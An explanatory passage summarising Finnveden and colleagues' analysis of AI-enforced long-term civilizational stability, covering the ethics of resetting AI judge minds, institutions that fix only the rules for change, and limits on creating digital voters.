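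Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it was willing to give up economic growth and new technology. They are less confident about designing loyal AI and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. If the civilization met no aliens, they think it more likely than not that it could last a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

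### Minds that wake up to judge one case

The proposal may also harm the minds that carry it out. Finnveden and colleagues say that some of their methods, including frequent resets, would raise severe ethical problems if someone used them on human minds. AI systems might matter morally too. A fresh copy of the original judge might be started, learn that its founders died a million years ago, decide one case and then be deleted. An institution that constantly tested and reset its systems might repeat this billions of times.

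The result would be particularly perverse if the founders had created the institution to prevent suffering, since they could keep every faction from creating suffering minds and yet fill their own courts with them. Finnveden and colleagues think it may well be possible to design AI systems that these methods don't harm. They leave open whether such an institution would be a moral catastrophe, partly because unscrupulous people might build one anyway. Bargainers who care about suffering would want to settle this before the enforcer has its weapons, while the design is still easy to change.

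### Fixing only the rules for change

The founders could also fix much less. Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that a good institution would resist every source of change except a few that its founders had approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The enforcer would protect fair elections and open debate, and accept whatever they produced. This would work better for the slaveholders' AI, because the institution could check whether the AI had followed the agreed method of reflection instead of comparing its conclusion with the founders' views.

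But a fair procedure can produce what the bargain was meant to prevent. If a faction votes honestly to create suffering minds, an enforcer that protects only the faction's elections will allow it. The bargainers could also make a few prohibitions permanent and leave everything else open, much as the Basic Law protects certain principles from amendment but allows changes to most other provisions. Each extra prohibition makes it more likely that one of them is a mistake nobody can correct.

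The AI institutions would also need rules about who counts as a voter. A faction of digital minds could make a billion copies of itself before an election, or design children who always vote as their parents did. Either tactic could decide the winner in advance, even if the votes were counted accurately. To keep the future open to change by vote, the institutions would have to restrict how people create new voters and what preferences they may give them.
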